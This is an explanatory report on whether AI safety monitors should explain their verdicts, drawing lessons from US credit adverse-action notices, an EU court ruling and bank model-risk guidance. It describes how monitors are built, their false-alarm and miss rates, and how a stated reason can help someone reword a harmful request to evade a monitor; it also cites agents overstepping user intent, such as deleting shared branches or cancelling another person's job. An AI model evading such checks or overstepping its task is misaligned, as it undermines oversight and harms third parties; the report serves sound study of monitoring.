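# Should AI safety monitors have to give reasons? Lessons from credit, model risk and anti-money-laundering rules

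## Safety monitor verdicts and the question of giving reasons

A safety monitor is an automated system, often an AI model, that checks the inputs, outputs or actions of another AI system. AI companies use monitors mainly to keep people from getting help with things like weapons and cyberattacks, and to keep AI agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and browsing the web) from doing damage nobody asked for. A monitor's decision on a single case is called its verdict. The monitor can allow the case, flag it for review, block it, or send it to a less capable model.

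Whether a safety monitor should give reasons for its verdicts is unsettled. US finance has long dealt with much the same problem in refused loans, the statistical models banks rely on, and payments that look like money laundering, and it has no single answer for all three.

### Where a monitor sits

The simplest place for a monitor is in front of the model, where it checks the user's request. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, classifiers from Meta and Google, can work this way, sorting text by type of harm. Checking only the request is fast because the main model doesn't have to run. The drawback, according to *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), is that the label doesn't depend on which model will answer. A monitor that sees only the request has to reject any request that could lead some model to produce harmful output, even if the model in question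 would have answered it harmlessly.

A monitor can instead check the answer. As the model streams its text, a small classifier scores the text so far at a few checkpoints and cuts the answer off if the score is too high. The verdict then depends on what the model wrote, and it can arrive partway through the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, advises discarding any partial answer that a block has interrupted.

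The checks on Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, cover everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. A user blocked this way has little chance of guessing why.

A monitor can check an AI agent's action after the agent decides on it but before it is carried out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a monitor for the company's coding agent. Harmless operations such as reading a file skip the check. For the rest, a fast filter gives a yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, and only then, a slower pass reasons through the case and gives the final verdict. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the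 agent to "clean up old branches", and the monitor blocks the agent's attempt to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Some monitors work after the fact. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* reviews an agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so a destructive command may already have finished when the alert goes out, and stopping the agent does not undo it. In March, Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) described how OpenAI reviewed its own coding agents' sessions after they ended and passed suspicious ones to people. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company had several layers: probes on the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response.

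*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control acts before or during an event to prevent failure. Oversight either works afterward or belongs to governance, and aims at detection, repair and better incentives. The distinction affects what a reason can be used for, because an explanation that comes with a block can change what the person does next, whereas one that comes a day later can only help with cleaning up and fixing the monitor.

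### The verdicts and who bears them

Blocking is the bluntest verdict and, on Anthropic's newest models, not always the usual one. When a classifier fires on a biology question to Fable 5, the system passes the question to Claude Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. This is a fallback: a less capable model answers the blocked request, so the user is not refused outright. The user sees a notice that the model has changed. Other cases get no second model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning among the requests that its classifiers block outright. (A model can also decline a request on its own, because of its training. That is the model's refusal, and no monitor has given a verdict.)

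A flag is weaker than a block. OpenAI says that a flag on an agent means somebody should review the agent's actions, and does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed.

A monitor's verdict most obviously affects the user, who may lose only some quality in the answer. Developers who build products on a model have more at stake, because a block can break their software in front of customers and cost them money. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, to discourage people from probing its safeguards at scale. These charges apply in categories where it measures few false positives.

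If OpenAI's monitor stops a conversation in the API (the interface through which software calls the model), nobody can resume it, and the agent's operator, meaning the person or firm responsible for its task, has to work out what the agent had already changed. Monitors also affect people who were never in the conversation. When a user told a coding agent to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the closest name on a shared computing cluster, which may have been someone else's. The owner of such a job depends on the monitor without knowing that it exists. Independent testers are also third parties. Several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

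### Why a good monitor can be wrong most of the time

A monitor can err by blocking or flagging a harmless case (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). Even when both error rates are low, nearly all of its flags can be mistakes if harmful cases are rare.

Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

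| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,100 | about 994,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of roughly 5,100 flags, 99 are correct, or about 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

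share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is 0.0001, the share of flags that are correct depends mostly on the false positive rate, *f*. Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 99 would barely change that share. For even half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall about fiftyfold, to 0.01%. If one request in ten were harmful, about 96% of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

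These numbers are invented, but the 0.5% false-alarm rate is close to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for its action monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The 99% catch rate looks generous, since the same monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of alarms were false across mainstream monitors of AI agents. That is well below the 98% in the example, as one would expect if unsafe behavior was much more common in the test material than in ordinary traffic.

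So a flag alone is poor evidence against anyone. In the example, a company that suspended accounts because of one flag would be wrong about 49 times in 50. The affected person often has information the monitor lacks that would separate the 99 true flags from the 5,000 false ones, such as that she is a nurse or that she owns the server she is attacking. An appeal lets her supply that information, and a reason helps her judge which information is worth sending.

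The errors also fall more heavily on people whose legitimate work resembles harmful work. A security researcher may be blocked more often in a week than most users are in a year. Some of this overblocking is deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. In August the company narrowed the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. It still blocks a band of requests that are very likely harmless, which Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls a safety margin.

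Anthropic also aims to block professional virology and toxicology, because the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons. When the classifier blocks a harmless vaccine researcher under this policy, it is working as intended. The researcher can't tell from the block alone whether the monitor made a mistake or the policy excludes their field, though the two call for different responses.

Taking a second look at every flag can reduce wrongful blocks, but it can also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's action monitor has a second look built in. Its fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower second pass reduced this to 0.4%. The second pass also cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged, which raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

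Human reviewers can also miss dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one permission prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the monitor, and the human rate fell to about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The testers were approving an agent's commands, not judging appeals, and they were not working on their own projects. Still, a reviewer who sees 50 harmless cases for every harmful one is in a similar position. Reviewing the 5,100 flags would also take about 850 hours at ten minutes each.

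### Three audiences for an explanation

Different people need different explanations of a monitor's verdict. Suppose a monitor blocks a hospital toxicologist who asks how a nerve agent acts on the body. As the affected person, she wants to know what in her request caused the block and whether she can do anything to change it. The company's internal reviewer, whose job is to find faults in the monitor, needs the score, the threshold, the rule behind them and some idea of how often the monitor blocks other toxicologists. An outside authority, such as a regulator, cares less about her case than about the pattern across all users and whether the company acts when it finds a user who really is dangerous.

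Much of what helps the reviewer would be useless to the toxicologist and useful to a poisoner. US finance has a separate arrangement for each of these audiences:

- For the affected person, a US lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, which contains either the specific reasons or, in the wording of the rule that America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes, notice of a right to receive them within 30 days if the applicant asks within 60.
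- For the internal reviewer, there is model risk management, the practices by which a bank tests, documents and oversees the models it relies on, under guidance that the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced in April and that sets no enforceable standards.
- For the outside authority, a financial institution that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report, a confidential report to the US Treasury, and must not tell the customer that it has done so.

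A lender thus has to explain a refusal to the borrower, while a bank that reports a suspicious payment has to keep the report secret from the customer. Neither rule is obviously misguided, since a refused borrower is seldom an adversary and a money launderer always is. Safety monitors are harder to write a rule for because the same monitor flags both the 5,000 and the 99.

Five questions make the financial duties comparable with one another and with what AI companies do now.

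1. Who receives the reason? It may be a person, a reviewer or an agency. With Claude Code it is first of all the agent, which gets the reason for the block along with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a human.
2. How specific is it? A developer whose request Anthropic blocks gets a policy category, such as "cyber", and a one-sentence explanation. Both can be empty.
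3. When does it come? It can arrive with the verdict, later on request, or only after the damage.
4. What stays secret? Anthropic's response to developers has no field for the classifier's score or for the passage that set it off.
5. Who checks it? Somebody has to be able to find out whether the stated reason was true and the verdict sound. OpenAI cautions that its alerts to operators are not a complete audit history.

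Whether users get reasons can vary even within one company. A ChatGPT user whose agent OpenAI has paused can often open the findings, read a full explanation and let the agent carry on. But OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* states that no detailed explanation is available on a phone or under a zero data retention agreement, by which OpenAI does not keep the content of requests. In the second case, privacy conflicts with explanation because the company can't draw on records it has promised not to keep.

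### What is in dispute

The case for giving reasons starts with those 5,000 people. Someone who doesn't know why a monitor blocked her cannot show that it was wrong. She can only guess, give up or complain in general terms. She lacks recourse, meaning a step she could take that would change the decision. Recourse does exist in some cases. For example, Anthropic runs verification programs that give vetted security and life-science organizations looser restrictions, but a person has to know which restriction she has hit before she can apply to the right program.

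Unexplained verdicts are also hard to audit. Manheim and Homewood count the right to appeal an automated decision to a human as a form of oversight, and they stress that overseers must understand the system well enough to detect its failures. An auditor can learn very little from a log that records only "blocked".

All of this assumes that the reason is true. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what actually produced the decision, and nobody can assume it with AI monitors. A classifier turns text into a score. Any explanation of a high score is produced separately, and it may sound sensible but have nothing to do with the cause. An unfaithful reason could be worse than none, because the person would fix the wrong thing and the auditor would approve it.

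The case against giving reasons is that some of the people reading them are trying to evade the monitor. Evasion means changing how a harmful request or action looks so that the monitor passes it, without making it any less harmful. An attacker who is blocked without a reason can already reword and try again, but a reason may show him what to reword. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in June 2026, during a dispute over hidden limits in Fable 5. In a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it wrote that making safeguards visible makes them easier to work around and would for a time mean more false positives. If that is right, explanations would also hurt harmless users, who would be wrongly flagged more often.

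In the example, a reason sent with every flag goes to the senders of about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. That ratio is a strong argument for giving reasons if the harm is a rude poem but a weak one if it is a pathogen, so the ratio alone doesn't settle the question. It also matters how much a reason tells an attacker beyond what the block itself reveals, which experiments can measure.

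Recourse and evasion can be the same act, which makes the problem hard to solve. Anthropic advises Fable 5 users who keep running into a block that editing the earlier message before retrying often helps. A toxicologist can follow this advice by clarifying what she meant, but a poisoner can follow it too, and the monitor receives only the new wording.

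## What lenders must tell people they refuse

Lenders have a milder version of this problem. An applicant who learns why a lender turned her down can use the information to fix her finances or to make them look better than they are on her next application. Congress decided in 1976 that rejected applicants should get the reasons despite this risk.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* extended the ban to race, religion and several other characteristics, and gave refused applicants a right to reasons. According to a file on the bill in the Ford Library (1976), lenders would have to answer applications within 30 days and give specific reasons for a refusal if the applicant asked. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer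 finance, maintains the detailed rules, Regulation B, and an official commentary on them.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) traces the purposes of the duty to give reasons to a 1976 Senate report and two later court decisions. A lender that knows it will have to explain a refusal is less likely to discriminate, and if it does so anyway, the explanation may expose the discrimination. An applicant can correct wrong or incomplete information the lender relied on, and can learn what to improve before applying again (recourse). The Senate committee also expected the notices to increase competition among lenders.

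Each of these aims requires something different from a reason. To expose discrimination, the reason has to be the true cause of the refusal. To help an applicant correct an error, it has to let her recognize which fact about her the lender got wrong. If the facts are right and she wants to do better next time, she also needs to know how much has to change, and the notice contains very little information about that.

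### When a notice is due

The duty covers more than refused loans. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines adverse action to include closing an account, refusing to raise a credit limit when asked, and worsening a customer's terms, unless the change in terms applies to nearly all accounts of that kind. Offering an applicant much less than she asked for also counts, unless she accepts the offer.

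A lender owes no notice under this rule when the law forbids the loan, when it doesn't offer that type of credit, or when it acts because the customer has fallen behind on the account in question. Lenders therefore mostly owe reasons for their judgments about a person, not for the limits of what they sell, and AI companies make both kinds of refusal.

CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, and 30 days from taking adverse action on an existing account to notify the customer. If the lender makes a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't take up, it has 90 days from the counteroffer. The notice must normally be in writing and must identify the lender and the federal agency that oversees the lender. Lenders that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. A business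 with more than $1 million in annual revenue gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

A lender may call an application incomplete if it lacks the information to decide. It can also write to the applicant, specify what is missing and give her a reasonable time to send it. But if it had enough information to decide and refused her, it cannot give incompleteness as the reason.

### What counts as a reason

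The statute (U.S. Code, 2020) requires a statement of reasons to contain the specific reasons for the action. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that counted most. It does not allow a lender to just tell an applicant that she failed to meet its internal standards or policies, or that her score was too low, both of which could be true of almost anyone the lender refuses.

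How many reasons is a matter of custom more than law. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, sets no number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons have to describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This holds even if the factor looks irrelevant to her. If the age of her car cost her the loan, the notice has to include the age of her car. (A refusal that rests on a suspicious activity report is a harder case, because the bank must keep the report secret.)

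Many lenders combine a score with a human review, so the commentary also specifies which stage the reasons must come from. If the applicant fails on the score, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes and a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same facts. If her score falls between a pass and a fail and the officer then refuses her, the lender must draw on both. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the lender must name it. AI companies that use several monitors in sequence would need a similar rule, because the monitor that flags a case and the one that decides it may react to different things.

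A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the decision is based at least partly on a credit bureau's report. It binds employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. According to the Federal Reserve's summary, a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and list the key factors that hurt it, in order of importance. The list can include up to four factors, or five if one of them is how often others have requested the person's credit report.

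A lender can't substitute one notice for the other, because the key factors explain the score and the lender may have refused the applicant for another reason. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must also do more than disclose that it looked at a credit report. If it refused the applicant because the report showed overdue debts, it has to give overdue debts as the reason. Rules in the Federal Register, in effect since January 2011, also generally require a notice when a credit report leads a lender to offer someone materially worse terms than a substantial share of its customers can get.

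### How a scorecard produces reasons

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several factors, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The example below has a pass mark of 100 and three factors, though real scorecards usually have more factors. Credit use is the share of an applicant's available credit that she has drawn. Recent inquiries are the number of times lenders have recently checked her credit report because she applied to them. The averages are for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark.

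| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average | Below maximum | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 35 | 75 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Account age | 20 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 65 | 135 | 103 | 70 | 38 |

Credit use is the main reason on any measure, but the second reason depends on the comparison. She scored 20 points below the maximum on account age and 10 below it on recent inquiries, so account age comes second on that measure. Compared with the average, she scored 5 points lower on account age and 8 lower on recent inquiries, so recent inquiries come second.

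The average is the better guide here. People who pass get, on average, only 25 of the 40 points for account age, so her 20 is not unusual. But they get nearly all the points for inquiries, and she got half. Comparing with the maximum favors the factors worth the most points, and would tend to put the same reasons on everyone's notice.

The commentary lists two acceptable methods. In both, the lender subtracts the applicant's points on each factor from the average for that factor and reports the factors with the largest gaps. One method uses the average among applicants who just passed, as in the table, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use a different method if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. For this applicant, using the maximum instead of the table's averages gives a different second reason, so a lender that relied on the maximum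 would need to show that its results agreed with those of one of the two methods.

The approved methods can also disagree. Suppose applicants as a whole average 30 points on account age and 17 on inquiries. She is 10 points short of the average on account age and 7 short on inquiries, so account age becomes the second reason. Both answers are accurate, but one compares her with people who barely passed and the other with the average applicant. Even with a model this simple, whether a reason is accurate can depend on whom the applicant is compared with, and the notice doesn't have to state which comparison the lender used.

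### What the notice leaves out

Regulation B doesn't require a lender's refusal notice to include the scoring weights, the pass mark or the applicant's points. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary allows a lender to write "length of residence" when it means that the applicant hasn't lived at her address for long enough.

This limits what a refused applicant can do to get approved later. Suppose the lender lists credit use and recent inquiries, and over the next year she brings both up to the average. Her new total is 60 + 20 + 18 = 98, and the lender refuses her again. If she had put all her effort into credit use and earned the full 75 points, she would have passed with 105. Both reasons on her notice were true, but she could not tell from them which plan would work.

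The same omissions limit gaming. An applicant who wants to seem creditworthy when she isn't learns that credit use matters, but not how far to lower it or for how long. She could test this by applying repeatedly, but the lender may take 30 days to answer each application, and each new one can add an inquiry that lowers her score. An AI monitor returns a verdict in seconds, so leaving out the threshold protects it much less.

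An applicant who raises her credit score by paying off debt usually does become a safer borrower, so the lender has little reason to mind that the notice prompted her to do it. But if she raises it by moving the debt where the scorecard doesn't count it, she has fooled the lender. Leaving the weights out of the notice helps guard against this, though the commentary doesn't present the omission as a defense.

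### Models too complex to explain

The method above works because a scorecard assigns points to each factor separately. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of factors so that the effect of one depends on the others, leaving no separate points to compare with an average. Lenders can use statistical methods to estimate how much each factor contributed, but the accuracy of those estimates has to be tested by experiment.

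In the 2022 circular, the CFPB said the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applied in full even to lenders whose models made the reasons for a refusal difficult or impossible to identify. A lender that could not give such reasons while using a model could not lawfully use it for that decision, and failing to understand the model was no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanations produced after the fact only approximate the model. A lender relying on them would have to check that they were accurate, which might not be possible for the most opaque models.

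In September 2023 the CFPB issued a second circular, published in the Federal Register the next April (CFPB, 2024), about the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms. A lender could not tick the nearest reason if the real one was missing from the list, or use a broad reason to hide a surprising one. If a model refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender believed that her profession predicted her income. If a lender cut a customer's limit because of where he shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission had already accused the lender CompuCredit of reducing credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and nightclubs.

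The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists them among dozens of documents withdrawn that day, including a 2022 opinion on applying the law to existing accounts.

Withdrawing the circulars removed no legal requirements, because they were statements of policy that, by their own terms, imposed none. The statute still requires specific reasons and has no exception for complicated technology. Regulation B still rules out a bare reference to the score, and its definition of adverse action still includes closing an existing account. The commentary's standard of accuracy remains, as does the warning against ticking the nearest box, which the circulars quoted from Regulation B's appendix.

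The 2022 circular's main conclusion is hard to avoid even without the circular, because a lender that can't identify its reasons can't state them accurately. The 2023 examples are easier to dispute. A lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough, and a court would have to interpret the word "specific" without the agency's illustrations. Lenders also no longer have a clear signal of what the CFPB would pursue, although state attorneys general and other federal agencies can enforce consumer finance law too.

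### The April 2026 changes

The CFPB's 2026 rule amending Regulation B did not change the text of section 1002.9, which contains the notice duty. The CFPB issued the rule on April 22, and it has been in effect since July 21. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it made three main changes. It removed liability for disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

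The rule does affect what a refused applicant can do with a notice. Suppose a lender's notice tells a woman she was refused because of her profession, and most people in that profession are women. Under the old text, she could have used the notice as a first step toward showing that the lender's model disadvantaged women without good cause, but the new text requires her to show intent. The law firm Husch Blackwell explains in *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) that a lender still breaks the rule if it deliberately uses profession as a stand-in for sex. The firm adds that some state laws, and the Fair Housing Act for mortgages, still allow claims based on effects alone.

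Fair-housing groups and two analytics firms have sued to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and the Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Congress created the notice partly to expose discrimination, but for now federal credit rules give applicants fewer ways to act on any discrimination it exposes.

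### The European right to an explanation

European law treats explaining a refusal as a matter of data protection, and requires a fuller explanation. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her uncreditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her, and claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

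The company's explanation didn't match the refusal. The score it sent CK showed very good credit, but the profile behind the refusal apparently showed her as unable to pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she needed the formula, the value she was given for each factor and the range of data that would have received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had produced with the same calculation in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

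The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the law required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and to contest the result. Handing over the formula or describing every step of the calculation would not meet this duty, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either.

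The judges suggested that it might be enough instead to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The applicant in the scorecard example, for instance, could be told that she would have passed if she had drawn a much smaller share of her credit. She could then have chosen the plan that worked. This would also reveal part of what the American notice leaves out, since a person who knows how much change is enough knows roughly where the pass mark is.

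Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The decision also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

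An American lender, by contrast, can leave its weights out of the notice without justifying this to anyone. That is cheaper and more predictable than having a court decide case by case. But the European procedure lets someone outside the company check the explanation against the real calculation while keeping the calculation secret. This is probably the ruling's most useful idea for AI monitors, whose operators fear evasion more than competition. However, the judges were dealing with trade secrets and other people's personal data, and did not consider whether an explanation could help someone get around a safeguard.

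### Whether the notices work

These texts set out what a refused applicant may demand, but they don't show whether the notices do any good. The Senate committee predicted that lenders would discriminate less if they had to explain their refusals. To test that, researchers would have to compare lending with and without the duty, or follow refused applicants and count how many corrected an error or later got a loan. Regulation B does not require lenders to collect that kind of information.

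For 25 months, a lender must keep a consumer's application, the information it used and the reasons it gave, and it must keep them longer if it knows that it is under investigation. An examiner could use these files to check whether the stated reasons match the scores. Outside researchers have less data. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans. That information could have shown how often lenders gave each reason and to whom.

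An applicant is badly placed to check whether the reason she is given is true. CK could tell something was wrong because she had lost a contract over her credit, and the company then rated it as very good. Even then, it took a data protection authority and several courts to establish what she was owed. If the company had sent her a false but plausible reason, she would have had no grounds to dispute it.

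## How banks must justify a model to reviewers

A bank's own reviewers can open the model and run it, so they can check what CK could not. From 2011 until April 2026, US banks took their standards for this review mainly from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the Federal Reserve letter that came with it.

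The two agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories and assumptions from statistics, economics, finance or mathematics to turn data into numerical estimates. Credit scorecards and programs that forecast trading losses are models in this sense. A method that relies on expert opinion also counts if it produces a number. A safety monitor that scores how dangerous requests are would fit the definition, but an AI reviewer that reads a transcript and gives its judgment only in words would not. The agencies added in a footnote that banks should rigorously control such non-quantitative methods too.

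Model risk is the harm that can come from relying on a model, and the agencies gave two main causes. The model may be wrong, or a bank may use a sound model for something it wasn't built to do. An AI company would make the second mistake if it trained a classifier on chat messages and then used it to check an agent's commands.

The agencies' guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. Reviewers aren't independent if their bonuses depend on the model's launch, and they lack standing if managers ignore them. Standing is hard to judge from an organization chart, so the agencies suggested looking for examples of a bank changing a model, or how it used one, because of a review. An outsider could ask an AI company for examples of the same kind.

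User complaints are a poor substitute for this kind of review. The agencies warned that users are less likely to challenge a result that favors them, and a trader has little reason to object to a model that makes his positions look safe. The bias is probably worse with safety monitors. People will complain when the monitor blocks a harmless request, but those who get a harmful request through won't report it. A company that adjusts its monitor in response to complaints will therefore hear almost entirely about false positives.

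### Justifying the model, not the decision

A bank following this guidance has to justify the model as a whole, not each decision it makes with the model. The agencies wrote that the purpose of comparing forecasts with results "is to test the model, not individual forecast values."

The main example was value at risk, a standard measure of how much a portfolio could lose. If a trading desk's one-day value at risk is $10 million at the 95% level, it should lose more than $10 million on only about 5 days in 100. A single $12 million loss does not prove the model wrong, because the model allows for some days like that. If the desk loses more than $10 million on 15 days in 100, the model almost certainly understates the risk.

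A scorecard can pass this kind of test and still turn down an applicant who would have repaid. Likewise, a reviewer might well accept the monitor in the earlier example because its false positive rate is only 0.5%, even though it wrongly flags about 5,000 people. Validation gives those people no reason or recourse. But the bank can show reviewers the weights and thresholds without revealing them to applicants, so validation largely avoids the problem of evasion.

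### The three parts of validation

Validation means checking that a model works as intended. The 2011 text divided validation into three parts. It called for people with no role in building or using the model to do most of this work, before the model's first use and regularly afterward, with a review at least once a year.

1. **Conceptual soundness** is about whether the design makes sense. Validators examine the developers' evidence for their choice of method, variables and data, and compare it with alternatives. They also change the inputs. If a small change in an applicant's income moves her score a lot, the model may be unstable.
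2. **Ongoing monitoring** is about whether the model still works as customers and markets change. Validators check that the data are accurate and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They compare the model with other models, and they study overrides, the cases in which staff set its output aside. If staff override it often, or usually improve on it when they do, the model probably needs rebuilding.
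3. **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. One form of it, back-testing, uses a period that the developers did not use to build the model. When a bank revises a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes, and if the new one does no better, it probably needs more work.

The agencies also wanted each bank to keep an inventory of all its models. The inventory would list each model's purpose, inputs and any limits on use, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validation. One reason for a single list was that models can fail together. Suppose two safety monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests will get past both. But if their developers trained them on the same examples, they may miss mostly the same requests, and close to 10% could get past both.

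Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it operates, its limitations and its key assumptions. The agencies recognized that developers who know a model well may see little point in writing this down, and told banks to give developers incentives to do it.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's 2012 losses are a good test of this guidance, which had been in place for about nine months when the bank approved the risk model involved. Traders in the bank's Chief Investment Office in London, including one nicknamed the London Whale, lost about $6.2 billion on very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default.

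In January 2012 the office was exceeding its limit on value at risk. At the end of that month the bank switched the office to a new model, which roughly halved the reported figure and put the office back under the limit while its positions were still growing. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

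*Model Risk Governance* (Osterrieder, 2025), a set of lecture slides, describes the case as traders modifying the model to reduce reported risk. The bank's investigators, who reported in January 2013, also found more mundane faults. Staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One spreadsheet was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the result was half as large as it should have been, and the market looked less volatile than it was.

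In their 2011 text, the agencies had warned about nearly every part of this. They described user-built spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk, recommended testing old and new versions side by side, and warned about users who benefit from a model's results. JPMorgan had a separate group for reviewing models, but it approved the new one after only limited back-testing.

So the bank's review process looked like effective challenge but didn't provide much of it. A reviewer with enough standing could have delayed the model by asking why risk had halved while the positions were growing. A reviewer of safety monitors should be just as suspicious when a new version halves the number of flags. The new version may be raising fewer false alarms or missing more harmful requests, and a company that wants fewer blocks has a motive to assume the first explanation. For example, when Anthropic cut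 its biology fallbacks by about 85%, a reviewer would have needed to know how the change affected the miss rate.

### The 2026 replacement

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but is much shorter and looser.

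| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the agencies supervised, with lighter steps for small ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods in general | Complex methods only, without simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Validators | Generally people who neither built nor use the model | Rigor matters more than where validators sit in the organization |
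| Frequency | Review at least once a year | Varies with the model |
| Use before validation | Allowed if validation isn't feasible, with other controls | Also allowed for an urgent business need, with other controls |

The agencies also cut the passage on documentation from three paragraphs to two sentences. In 2011 they wrote, "Without adequate documentation, model risk assessment and management will be ineffective." In 2026 they wrote, "Adequate documentation helps to support effective model risk management," followed by a sentence that mentions continuity of operations, tracking exceptions and repairing models. Other passages still call for documenting a model's design and any changes to a vendor's product, but the agencies dropped the standard that someone unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand it. That standard specified who must be able to follow an explanation and what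 they must learn from it, which is more than most rules on explaining AI do.

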